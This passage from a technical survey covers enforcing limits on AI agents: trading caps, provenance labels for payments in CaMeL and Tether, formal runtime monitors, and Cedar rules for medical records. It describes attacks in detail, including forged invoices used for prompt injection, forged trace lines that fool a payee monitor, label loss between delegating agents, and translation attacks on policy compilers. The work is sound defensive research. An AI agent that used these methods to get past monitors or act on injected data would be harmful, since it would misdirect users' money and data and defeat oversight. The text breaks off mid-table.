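and it then adds v to R before it sends the order:

| Order | Per-order check | E + R before | E + R + v | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 4.9 | Passes | 0 | 4.9 | Send |
| Second, 4.9 | Passes | 4.9 | 9.8 | Send |
| Third, 4.9 | Passes | 9.8 | 14.7 | Block |

When the exchange reports a trade, the gate moves the trade's value from R to E. When the exchange confirms a cancellation, the gate subtracts the unused amount from R. The total can therefore go down, unlike the counters in Ray's analyzable rule language, but the gate can still check each order exactly.

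The reservation is necessary because trades take time to execute and report. If the gate counted only executed trades, the agent could send all three orders before the exchange reported the first one. E would be zero at each check, and all three would pass. Knight's position limits had this weakness because they ignored outstanding orders. One commenter on the draft rule proposed measuring credit limits by executions, but the SEC chose orders entered because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone sees the results.

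Simultaneous orders can also exceed the cap. Suppose the first order has gone through and the other two arrive at the same moment at two copies of the gate. Each copy reads a total of $4.9 million, calculates a new total of $9.8 million and approves its order. Both then record $9.8 million, although the agent has committed $14.7 million. To prevent this, the gate must read the total, compare it with the cap and add the new amount in one indivisible step. Whichever order comes first then raises the total to $9.8 million, and the gate rejects the other.

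The gate should also reserve part of the day's allowance for an order before sending it. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a live order that the total doesn't include. If the gate reserves first, a crash only ties up allowance for an order that was never sent. The gate also can't release a reservation just because the exchange is slow to answer, since the order may still execute.

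With these precautions, a short proof covers every possible sequence of orders. The total E + R starts the day at zero. An approval raises it, but never above 10, and a cancellation lowers it. An execution moves value from R to E without raising the total, as long as the trade costs no more than the gate reserved for it. The total therefore never exceeds 10, whatever the language model proposes.

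The proviso about cost fails for market orders, which execute at whatever price is available. A limit order to buy states the highest acceptable price, so the gate can calculate the most it can cost. If the agent instead places a market order for 100,000 shares quoted at $49, the gate reserves $4.9 million, but at a price of $52 the purchase costs $5.2 million and breaks the per-order limit. The firm could forbid market orders or reserve at a pessimistic price, but only forbidding them preserves the proof, because the actual price could be even higher than the pessimistic one.

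Brokers that trade on several exchanges can also divide the limit in advance. In the SEC's example, a customer with a credit limit of $1 million and access to five venues gets $200,000 at each. The five checks don't have to communicate, but orders at one venue can't use credit left over at another. If the trading agent had $2 million at each of five venues, the gates would block even its first order of $4.9 million.

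Some trading strategies cancel most of their orders, so the SEC also lets a broker count an open order at less than its full value if a reasonable model predicts that such orders often won't execute. Suppose the broker counts the agent's open orders at half their value. The three orders then count as $7.35 million and pass. If all three execute, the agent has traded $14.7 million. Discounting open orders may be sensible risk management, and the SEC requires the broker to keep checking the model's accuracy. But with the discount, the cap will probably hold but isn't guaranteed to, even though the gate is an ordinary program with no language model in it.

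### The Lean-Agent Protocol

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a gate for financial agents that demands a mathematical proof for every trade. It uses Lean 4, a programming language in which people can write both programs and proofs. A small program called the Lean kernel checks whether a proof is valid. The proposed system, the Lean-Agent Protocol, works as follows:

1. Compliance officers write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades of more than 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital.
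2. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean.
3. Lean checks the translation for logical errors, and Aristotle repairs what Lean rejects. The finished rules go into a permanent store.
4. During trading, the agent proposes a tool call, such as a market order for 50,000 Apple shares.
5. A program called the orchestrator intercepts the call, adds facts such as the capital available, and forms the statement that this trade satisfies the stored rules.
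6. If the Lean kernel accepts a proof of the statement, the order goes out. Otherwise the system blocks the order and records the error.

Rashie calls the blocked orders "refuted", although failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is false. Blocking them is still the safe choice, and Agent-C does the same when Z3 can't decide.

For the daily cap, the statement about the second order is 4.9 ≤ 5 ∧ 4.9 + 4.9 ≤ 10, which Lean can prove. For the third order, the statement is 4.9 ≤ 5 ∧ 9.8 + 4.9 ≤ 10, which has no proof because it is false. An ordinary program gets the same two results by adding and comparing.

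A proof for each trade doesn't solve the difficult part of the example either, which is handling simultaneous orders. If two orders of 4.9 arrive together and the orchestrator reads an existing total of 4.9 for both, Lean will correctly prove that 4.9 + 4.9 ≤ 10 twice, and the agent will exceed its cap. The paper doesn't describe reserving an order's amount before checking the next one. The last phase of its plan includes a queue read by a single process, which could put simultaneous orders in sequence, but that process would still have to reserve each amount before taking the next order. A more valuable use of Lean would be to prove once that the gate's code keeps E + R at or below the cap for every sequence of orders.

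The English sentence in the first step can also be read in several ways. Suppose the firm has $50 million available in the morning. If the 10 percent limit applies to each trade, it is $5 million, and all three of the agent's orders pass. If it applies to the day's trades together, the second order breaks it. If "available" means what is left after earlier purchases, the limit for the second order is 10 percent of $45.1 million, or $4.51 million, and the gate blocks that order because it exceeds the limit on its own. Lean would accept a translation of any of these readings, because it checks only the logic. The medical-records case covers translation errors in more detail.

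Rashie accepts that the translation is the system's main weakness and describes how an attacker might get Aristotle to map a forbidden action to a permitted symbol. As a defense, Rashie proposes a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols. That should help with synonyms, but it wouldn't settle what "available" means. Rashie would also run the system inside a sandbox, which prevents code from reaching the rest of the computer. This limits the damage from malicious code, but it would not stop a wrongly approved order, which leaves through the channel that the gate itself opens.

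*Type-Checked Compliance* is a design by independent authors. It links to code and a demonstration but reports no measurements of its own, such as how many rules Aristotle translated correctly, how many forbidden trades the gate blocked or how long a check took. The first phase of the plan would supply some of these figures. The system would run alongside a live agent without being able to block anything, and researchers would compare Lean's results with the decisions of human compliance reviewers.

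The speed that Rashie advertises, about 5 microseconds per check, comes from Amazon Web Services' tests of Cedar, a language for access rules. AWS ran a Lean version of Cedar and the Rust version on the same inputs, and they took an average of 5 and 7 microseconds respectively. The Lean figure covers evaluating an access request, but not finding or checking a proof about a trade. It therefore doesn't establish that such a check is fast enough even for an agent that takes seconds to compose an order, though a check of simple arithmetic might well be. It is even weaker support for the claim that the system suits high-frequency trading.

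### What the rule says about probabilistic filters

The SEC adopted the market access rule 21 months before Knight's router failed, though Rashie presents the rule as a response to failures such as Knight's. Knight's case therefore shows that a legal duty to have hard limits doesn't by itself put them in place. Rashie also gives the loss as $440 million, while the SEC put it at more than $460 million in its order.

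Rashie's more important claim is that a filter based on a language model would fail the legal requirement of "exclusive control" even if it blocked 99.9 percent of forbidden trades, because the firm couldn't guarantee that it would block the rest. The SEC's explanation doesn't support this reading. Exclusive control is about who can adjust the controls, and a broker can have exclusive control over an unreliable filter. The relevant standard is "reasonably designed", and the SEC lets brokers use probabilistic models to estimate their exposure from open orders.

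A broker would still find it hard to justify using a language model to enforce a dollar limit, because an exact check takes one addition and one comparison. For suspected duplicates or manipulation, a well-tested statistical filter may be the best control available.

The claim that the Lean-Agent Protocol "directly" satisfies the rule is also too strong. A gate can prove that every order stays below a threshold, but the rule also requires the threshold to be appropriate for the customer and the firm. If someone set the agent's cap at $10 billion by mistake, Lean would prove that each order complied with that cap. The broker would still have to document the controls, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

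### FINRA on AI agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, publishes an annual report on the problems its examiners find. The 2026 edition, released on December 9, 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA defines agents as systems or programs that can autonomously perform and complete tasks on behalf of a user.

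FINRA didn't create separate rules for AI agents. *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) quotes its position that the existing rules and securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A summary by the consultancy iason lists the controls that FINRA advises firms to consider for agents, including restricted access, a record of the agent's actions and defined guardrails.

FINRA returned to the subject in January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) reports FINRA's concerns that agents may exceed their authority if firms don't define and enforce the limits, and that people may find it hard to reconstruct how an agent reached a decision in several steps. A gate addresses the first concern directly but only partly addresses the second, because its log can record which orders the agent proposed and which limit blocked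 them, but not why the agent proposed them.

FINRA's findings on ordinary trading systems are at least as useful to someone designing a gate, because they include mistakes that a correct proof wouldn't reveal. *Market Access Rule*, a section of the same FINRA report, lists several. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business. Others excluded certain types of order from their price checks, or ran several separate controls without looking at a customer's activity as a whole. Some had no adequate procedure for ending temporary limit increases. If a manager raises the trading agent's cap to $50 million for one afternoon and nobody resets it, the gate will work as proved the next morning but enforce the wrong cap.

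FINRA also distinguishes between hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which hold it until staff have reviewed it. It recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor check those reasons separately. Soft blocks suit requirements that a program can't decide exactly, such as the one on duplicate orders. An AI agent must not be able to release held orders, because it could then approve its own.

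The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027 include how firms monitor the AI they use in trading, according to the National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman about agents on retail trading platforms. On those platforms, the agent may belong to the customer, who can put a gate around it with limits as strict as they like. The broker can't rely on that gate to meet its own obligations, because the customer could change the limits at any time.

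## A payments agent: rules about where data came from

A cap like the trading agent's limits how much money can leave an account, but not where it goes. Suppose Nadia asks a payments agent to pay the March bill from her electricity company, Harbor Electric. The agent finds an invoice for $84.20 in her inbox and sends the money to the account number printed on it. A $200 cap allows this payment. But anyone can email Nadia, so a stranger may have written the invoice and put his own account number on it.

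A gate that checks only the proposed payment can't detect this, because an account number looks the same whoever supplied it. The bank needs a rule about provenance, the record of which source or earlier tool result a piece of data came from. The recipient's account number must come from Nadia or from a record that strangers can't change, such as her list of saved payees.

In indirect prompt injection, an email, web page or file contains instructions that the agent follows as if its user had given them. The false invoice is harder to catch in one respect, because it needs no instructions. Nadia did ask for a payment, and the stranger only has to change one number.

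### Labels and how they combine

To enforce a provenance rule, a program attaches a label to every value and carries it along as the agent works. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses labels with two parts. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, the sources record where a value came from, and the readers are the people who may see it. When the program computes z from x and y, z gets the sources of both, but only the readers they have in common:

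sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the payment includes a message that combines the customer number Nadia typed with the invoice number from the email. The message then has two sources, Nadia and the inbox. If only Nadia and Harbor Electric may see her customer number, then only they may see the message, so the program can stop it from going to anyone else.

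A combined value keeps the sources of all its inputs, so in a long task almost everything ends up untrusted. Someone has to restore trust deliberately, for example by asking Nadia to confirm the account number. This works only if she checks the number against something other than the email it came from.

### One bill payment with its labels

Let the rule for Nadia's agent be

sources(recipient) ⊆ {Nadia, saved payees} ∧ amount ≤ 200

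and suppose the agent takes everything from the invoice:

| Step | Value | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | "Harbor Electric" | Nadia |
| Find that company's March invoice | Text of the invoice | Nadia, inbox |
| Extract the amount | $84.20 | Nadia, inbox |
| Extract the account number | Account ending in 4471 | Nadia, inbox |
| Propose the payment | $84.20 to the account ending in 4471 | Recipient: Nadia, inbox |

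The program blocks the payment because the inbox is among the recipient's sources. It would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

A better plan looks up Harbor Electric in the saved payees and finds an account ending in 9025. The sources of that number are Nadia and the saved payees, so the rule allows the payment. The lookup must use the company name from Nadia's request. If it used the name printed on the invoice, a stranger could choose which of her payees the plan tried to pay. The rule would block that payment too, because the name's label would carry over to the account number.

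This rule lets the amount come from the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter one:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that may have come from an untrusted source. Under this rule, Nadia would have to state or confirm the $84.20 herself. That may not be worth the trouble for a small bill, because an inflated amount would still go to her real electricity company, which could refund it.

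### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives Nadia's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the invoice or anything extracted from it. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values such as the amount due, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, stores the results with their labels and checks the rules before each tool call.

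Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, proposed the division into two models in 2023. In Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he welcomed the system after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL adds the labels to this division. Without them, the division would still protect the choice of steps, but Nadia's plan already contains a payment, and a false account number would end up in it.

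CaMeL's guarantee therefore has two parts. The first is what Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call control-flow integrity. With M for the privileged model,

plan = M(request, tool descriptions)

and the invoice is not among the inputs. Its text can still influence which branch of the plan runs. If the plan adds a late fee when the invoice is overdue, a stranger can trigger the fee, but can't add a transfer that the plan doesn't contain. The second part is that no tool call runs unless its labeled arguments satisfy the rules.

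Both parts follow from how the interpreter works, although Nikolaou and colleagues note that the original paper listed its lack of formal treatment as a limitation. The guarantee holds only if the request is honest, the labels are correct and the rules are adequate. Even then, the quarantined model could still misread the amount.

It also weakens when users tell the agent to follow a document's instructions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two trials, with CaMeL's rules switched off, in which the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any tool. The plan had not changed, but the file determined what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues consider such requests outside the threats that CaMeL addresses.

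### Results on AgentDojo

The 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the test suite that Ray also used, cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of these tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Two attacks succeeded. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was a payment directed by a document. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the text the scoring program searched for.

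Others have measured larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports tests of an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49.

A plan can fail because the privileged model wrote it badly. The model has to write code that processes a tool's output without seeing an example, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes. The other failures happen because the rules block the task. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, CaMeL and their own system each blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks, even though there was no attack. A better model can avoid such a block only if the rules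 permit some way to do the task, like the lookup in Nadia's saved payees.

The rules also protect the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that with CaMeL's rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, none succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

### Plans checked in advance, and several agents

Three papers from 2026 extend CaMeL. CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states, marks which values are tainted in each state, and uses a model checker to search for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds such a path, the privileged model receives it and repairs the plan. Soteria's formulas can also require a value to come from a particular earlier call.

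CaMeLoT checks a plan before it runs, when less information is available. It can't determine who will have access to a shared file during the run, so it treats any value whose source is uncertain as tainted and leaves CaMeL to check who may read it. CaMeLoT fully covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for AgentDojo.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a screen. Fixing the plan in advance still protects these agents, but they use 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. An attacker can also still imitate something the plan provides for, such as a cookie banner, and other models used as extra checks had trouble telling the imitations from real ones.

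Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Suppose a coordinating agent gets Nadia's invoice from a mail agent and sends a payments agent the message "Pay this bill", followed by the text of the invoice. Even if every agent runs CaMeL, the invoice text loses its label when it passes from one agent to the next. The payments agent therefore treats the whole message as its user's request, and its privileged model reads the stranger's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three agents based on GPT-5.2. They also proved that any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if its agents can include tool results in their messages.

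Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. The instruction must not depend on any tool result, and the interpreter enforces this. The data travel separately, keep their labels and stay hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. To test the repair, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each combination of model and defense. The table shows how many succeeded:

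| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance, since attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. They also ran all the agents without rules on data, so the table doesn't show how well labels stop a false account number.

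On AssetOpsBench, a collection of professional tasks for groups of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

### A formal monitor on recorded attacks

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a separate monitor can detect from the trace alone. The researchers replayed recorded runs instead of running agents. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

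The first rules tested were five general ones, which require an earlier approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or operates a device. With GPT-4o, the agent broke at least one rule in 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, but also in 29.3 percent of the 123 runs without an attack. On STAC, the monitor flagged the harmful last step in 71.8 percent of cases. Three other monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number.

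The agreement shows that the monitors applied the rules correctly, but it doesn't show that the rules were useful. AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the rule on payments flagged every payment. A list of risky tools would have flagged the same payments. In τ-bench, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded conversations include a customer's approval before the agent changes anything.

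Kekatos and colleagues then wrote rules that refer to provenance. The monitor reports a violation when

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p)

where ◆ means "at some earlier point". The account p counts as known if it appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared among the user's contacts:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
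|---|---|---|
| Banking: approval before any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: approval before any data leaves | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: known contact | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule cut false alarms in banking from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also missed more attacks. The false alarm rate is still too high for a gate that blocks payments outright, though it might be tolerable for one that asks the customer.

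### Forged provenance

The payee rule relies on the monitor's record of the run, and an attacker can write to that record. Kekatos and colleagues took the 403 successful banking attacks that the payee rule had flagged and added one line to each trace that presented the attacker's account as a recipient. The monitor then accepted the payment in 94 percent of the traces. The same change defeated the contact rule in 99 percent of 203 office attacks. The attack didn't require deceiving the language model, because the monitor accepted any text in the right format.

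The repaired rule trusts an account number only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made:

known(p) ⇔ ●(lookup(t) ∧ ○result(t, p))

Here ● and ○ refer to the previous and the next event, so the result has to follow the lookup directly. None of the forged lines worked after this change, and the monitor flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of harmless runs as before. The two rules behave identically on unforged records, so a test without an attacker can't show which one is safe.

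The rule therefore depends on trustworthy provenance records, just as every gate depends on true state. Kekatos and colleagues state that their repair fails if an attacker can forge the lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. Treating senders as known payees is also risky, because a stranger who sends Nadia one cent would appear in her transaction history, and a genuine lookup would then return his account number. A list of payees that only Nadia can edit avoids this problem.

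### Labels on files: Tether

An agent with command-line access can run almost any program. It could save the false invoice's account number in a file and read it back ten steps later. Unless the file is labeled too, the system loses track of where the number came from.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a gate that keeps a label for every file and another, T, for everything the agent has read so far. Each label has one part for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. If σ(f) is the label of file f, and x ⊔ y is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both x and y, the main updates are

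read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)

write f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T

copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f) ⊔ (label of g's folder)

Suppose the agent uploads a file containing a harmless report to a website, then overwrites the file with a confidential server list and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because overwriting the file changed its label. Tether would still block the second upload if the agent had first copied the list through ten other files.

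Tether runs a command on a disposable copy of the file system instead of guessing the command's effects from its text. It holds back outgoing network requests and records which files the command reads and writes. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

The rules are written in Lean, so whoever writes them can prove properties of them. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the rules they used in their tests. One is that data labeled secret never reach the agent, however many steps it takes. A language model helps write the proofs, and Lean checks them. The proofs assume that Tether correctly recognizes what each command does, which Sistla and colleagues could test but not prove. When they had another model attack an early version, 40 percent of its attempts succeeded. After they corrected the errors this revealed,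 the model's attacks no longer succeeded.

They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the LLM judge in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on recorded runs from two collections of software tasks:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules in its prompt | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether can observe and interpret every step. Sistla and colleagues estimate that a fifth to a third of the runs in each collection would require someone to understand the content, such as a malicious change to a program the agent is allowed to edit. They also refined the rules by running them on the benchmark's own traces, so results on unfamiliar tasks may be worse.

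### Typed file tools and a general command line

Sistla and colleagues also use Dogwood, an AWS language for writing rules that check a log of earlier events, to show how much the choice of tools matters. Their rule forbids uploading a file if the agent copied the confidential list into it and hasn't overwritten it since.

If the agent has a typed tool, `CopyFile(source, destination)`, each copy leaves a log entry with two named fields. A program compares the source with the name of the confidential list and the destination with the name of the uploaded file. This check is exact for a single copy within Dogwood's time window, which is normally 24 hours.

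With a general command line, the log contains only the text of each command. A rule that looks for `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` misses `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which has the same effect. A longer list of commands won't solve the problem, because no program can determine what every possible command will do from its text. The rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read `data/servers.csv`, but this would also block harmless reports.

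Typed tools don't remove every difficulty. If the agent copies the list to a temporary file and then to the report, the rule has to connect two log entries, and a chain of three copies needs yet another rule. With m different tools that can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Tether needs one rule because the label travels with the data. (AWS has since combined Dogwood with a command line that records file access, which helps with the commands it supports.) But Tether is approximate too, in the cautious direction. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. A search through all folders opens secret files even when it finds nothing in them, and reads of this kind caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

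A payments agent rarely needs a command line. Its developers could instead give it a tool, `pay_bill(payee_id, amount)`, that accepts only saved payees. `pay_bill` could then never take an account number from an invoice, so the provenance rule would matter mainly for the tool that adds a payee.

### Signed payment mandates

Labels exist only inside the system that tracks them, so when Nadia's bank receives a payment order, it can't see where the account number came from or whether she asked for the payment. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to give merchants and banks evidence of what the customer authorized. The evidence is a cryptographically signed digital record called a mandate. If the customer's key is safe, the signature is valid only for the exact record she signed, so changing a single digit of the amount invalidates the signature.

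In the version Google announced, a customer who is present approves a cart mandate, which fixes the merchant, the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she instead signs an intent mandate, which describes what she wants and sets conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the bank or card network that an agent took part in the purchase.

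Under a cart mandate, the agent has little freedom after the signature but a great deal before it, because it chooses which merchant and which offer to present. Under an intent mandate, the agent can make any choice that the conditions permit. A gate can check a maximum price exactly, but a judge has to decide whether a pair of shoes fits the description "comfortable for long walks".

Neither mandate shows where the data came from. If the agent fills in the stranger's account number and Nadia signs without noticing, the signature is still valid. So the provenance check has to run before she signs, while it can still keep the false number off her screen. The signature then protects the approved details on their way to the bank. The bank also has to record which mandates it has honored, because a copy of a valid mandate also has a valid signature.

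## A medical-records agent: turning a written policy into enforceable rules

The rule for Nadia's payments was short enough for an engineer to write directly as a formula. A hospital's rules usually fill pages of prose, which must be translated into logic before a gate can enforce them. In autoformalization, a machine, usually a language model, does this translation. When Kamath and colleagues tried it on the shop's policy, the model produced a rule that, as printed, let an identified customer open someone else's profile. A similar mistake in a hospital could put a drug order in the wrong patient's record.

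### Patient records and MedAgentBench

Hospital record systems exchange data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the major vendors support. FHIR divides a record into typed entries. An Observation holds a measurement or lab result, a MedicationRequest holds a drug order, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a test or referral. An agent reads entries with GET requests and creates them with POST requests.

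MedAgentBench tests agents on such a system. According to *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), it consists of 300 tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates. Most take a single step, such as finding a lab value or placing an order. The 100 tasks in PhysicianBench come from real consultations between doctors and take an average of 27 tool calls each. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 46 percent of them. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to break a rule, so violation rates on MedAgentBench may be lower than in real clinical work.

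MedAgentBench scores only whether the agent did its task and has no safety policy. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that this is normal even for benchmarks meant to test safety. Of the 80 they reviewed, 49 stated no requirements and 19 stated only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Five had checkable rules for an agent as a whole, four of them for customer service and one for a voice assistant for cars.

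### An invented policy with 88 requirements

Hong and colleagues had language models write a policy for MedAgentBench. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and derives rules to prevent them, produced another 5,138 candidates. The researchers sampled, merged and split these into single requirements, ending up with 38. No medical expert took part.

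They then sorted the 88 requirements by whether a program could enforce them:

| Stage | Requirements left |
|---|---|
| Whole policy | 88 |
| Concern something that the agent can do | 57 |
| A program could enforce them | 34 |
| Hong and colleagues built a check | 23 |

The first 31 requirements to drop out only gave information, concerned the surrounding computer system, or assumed tools the agent doesn't have. The next 23 depended on things like tone, invented facts or common sense. Of the 34 enforceable requirements, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

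So a program could enforce 60 percent of the requirements that concern the agent, compared with 82 percent for the airline and 94 percent for the car assistant. The airline figure is higher than the 24 of 43 that a gate could cover on Kang and colleagues' list, partly because Hong and colleagues count consent as enforceable. In their design, ordinary code asks the user to confirm an action, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a conversation. Agent-C relies on the model to record the customer's approval. A fixed confirmation step avoids that reliance, although a busy doctor may still confirm an order without reading it.

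Hong and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5 on the 300 ordinary tasks and on 50 adversarial ones, in which a simulated user tries to make the agent break a rule. With general GET and POST tools, the agent broke at least one of the 23 rules in 39 percent of the ordinary tasks and 78 percent of the adversarial ones. Using eight typed tools instead, without any checks, reduced these rates to 23 and 62 percent. These figures include runs in which the agent couldn't supply a fact that the check needed. With the checks on, the rate is zero by construction, for the same reason that Agent-C's perfect score is circular.

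The checks didn't reduce the agent's usefulness. It completed 64 percent of the ordinary tasks with the general tools, 59 percent with the typed tools and 67 percent with the typed tools and the checks. The rise from 59 to 67 percent is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped the agent find a permitted way to finish.

### How Cedar decides

A request in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, states who is acting (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and any further facts (the context). Rules are of two kinds, permit and forbid. Cedar allows a request r exactly when

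(some permit rule matches r) ∧ ¬(some forbid rule matches r)

Suppose one rule permits doctors to order drugs, and another forbids ordering any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A doctor's order of penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy matches both rules, and Cedar blocks it because forbid rules override permit rules. A billing clerk's order of aspirin matches neither rule, and Cedar blocks it because it denies every request that no rule permits.

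Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, so enforcing a rule that a user must confirm each change to a record requires another program. That program reads the trace, determines whether the user has confirmed, and puts the answer into the context as a single true-or-false field for Cedar to read.

### A dose ceiling and a judgment, translated by hand

Take the rule "No single dose of acetaminophen may exceed 1,000 milligrams." In Cedar it becomes

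`forbid(principal, action == Action::"order_drug", resource) when { context.drug == "acetaminophen" && context.dose_mg > 1000 };`

This is about as easy as translation gets, because the drug and the dose are both fields of the request. Even so, the translator has to make several decisions. If the agent orders 2 grams and the program that fills the context copies only the number, Cedar compares 2 with 1,000 and allows a double dose. The name is a problem too, because drug orders usually identify a product by a code, and many products contain acetaminophen. The rule also says nothing about frequency, so an agent could order 1,000 milligrams every two hours. A daily ceiling would need

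dose × doses per day ≤ daily limit

and would still miss acetaminophen that the patient already takes under an earlier order, unless the gate looks that up.

Now take the rule "Order a drug only when clinically appropriate." No field of the request contains the answer. A developer can write a rule that stands in for this one, but each substitute means something different:

| Substitute | What the gate can guarantee | What can go wrong |
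|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in a field `appropriate` | The field says "true" | The model vouches for its own order |
| A list of exclusions, such as allergies | No listed exclusion applies | The reason against the drug isn't on the list |
| A doctor approves the exact order outside the model | Someone with a doctor's login approved it | The doctor approves without looking |
| An LLM judge reads the record | The judge said yes | The judge is wrong |

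For an irreversible order, a doctor's approval combined with a list of exclusions is probably the best of these.

PhysicianBench shows how much work it takes to check whether an agent's action is "appropriate". Physicians agreed in advance on what a good answer would contain for each patient, so a program could check whether the agent had ordered the expected drug at the expected dose and frequency. Liu and colleagues still used a language model to judge much of the clinical reasoning. A gate in a hospital has no agreed answer to check against, because physicians haven't prepared one for each new patient.

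### A pipeline that writes Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated the translation and tried it on the policy with 88 requirements. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A program turns the tool descriptions into a schema, which lists the possible actions and the type of each field.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
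3. Cedar's own tools check the rules for errors in syntax and types, for conflicts and for vacuous rules, which have no effect. The model receives any errors and tries again, up to three times.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text, and its comments also go back to the first model.

The different checks catch different mistakes, as one can see by putting errors into the dose rule:

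| Error | Check that can find it |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | Syntax |
| A comparison of the drug's name with a number | Schema |
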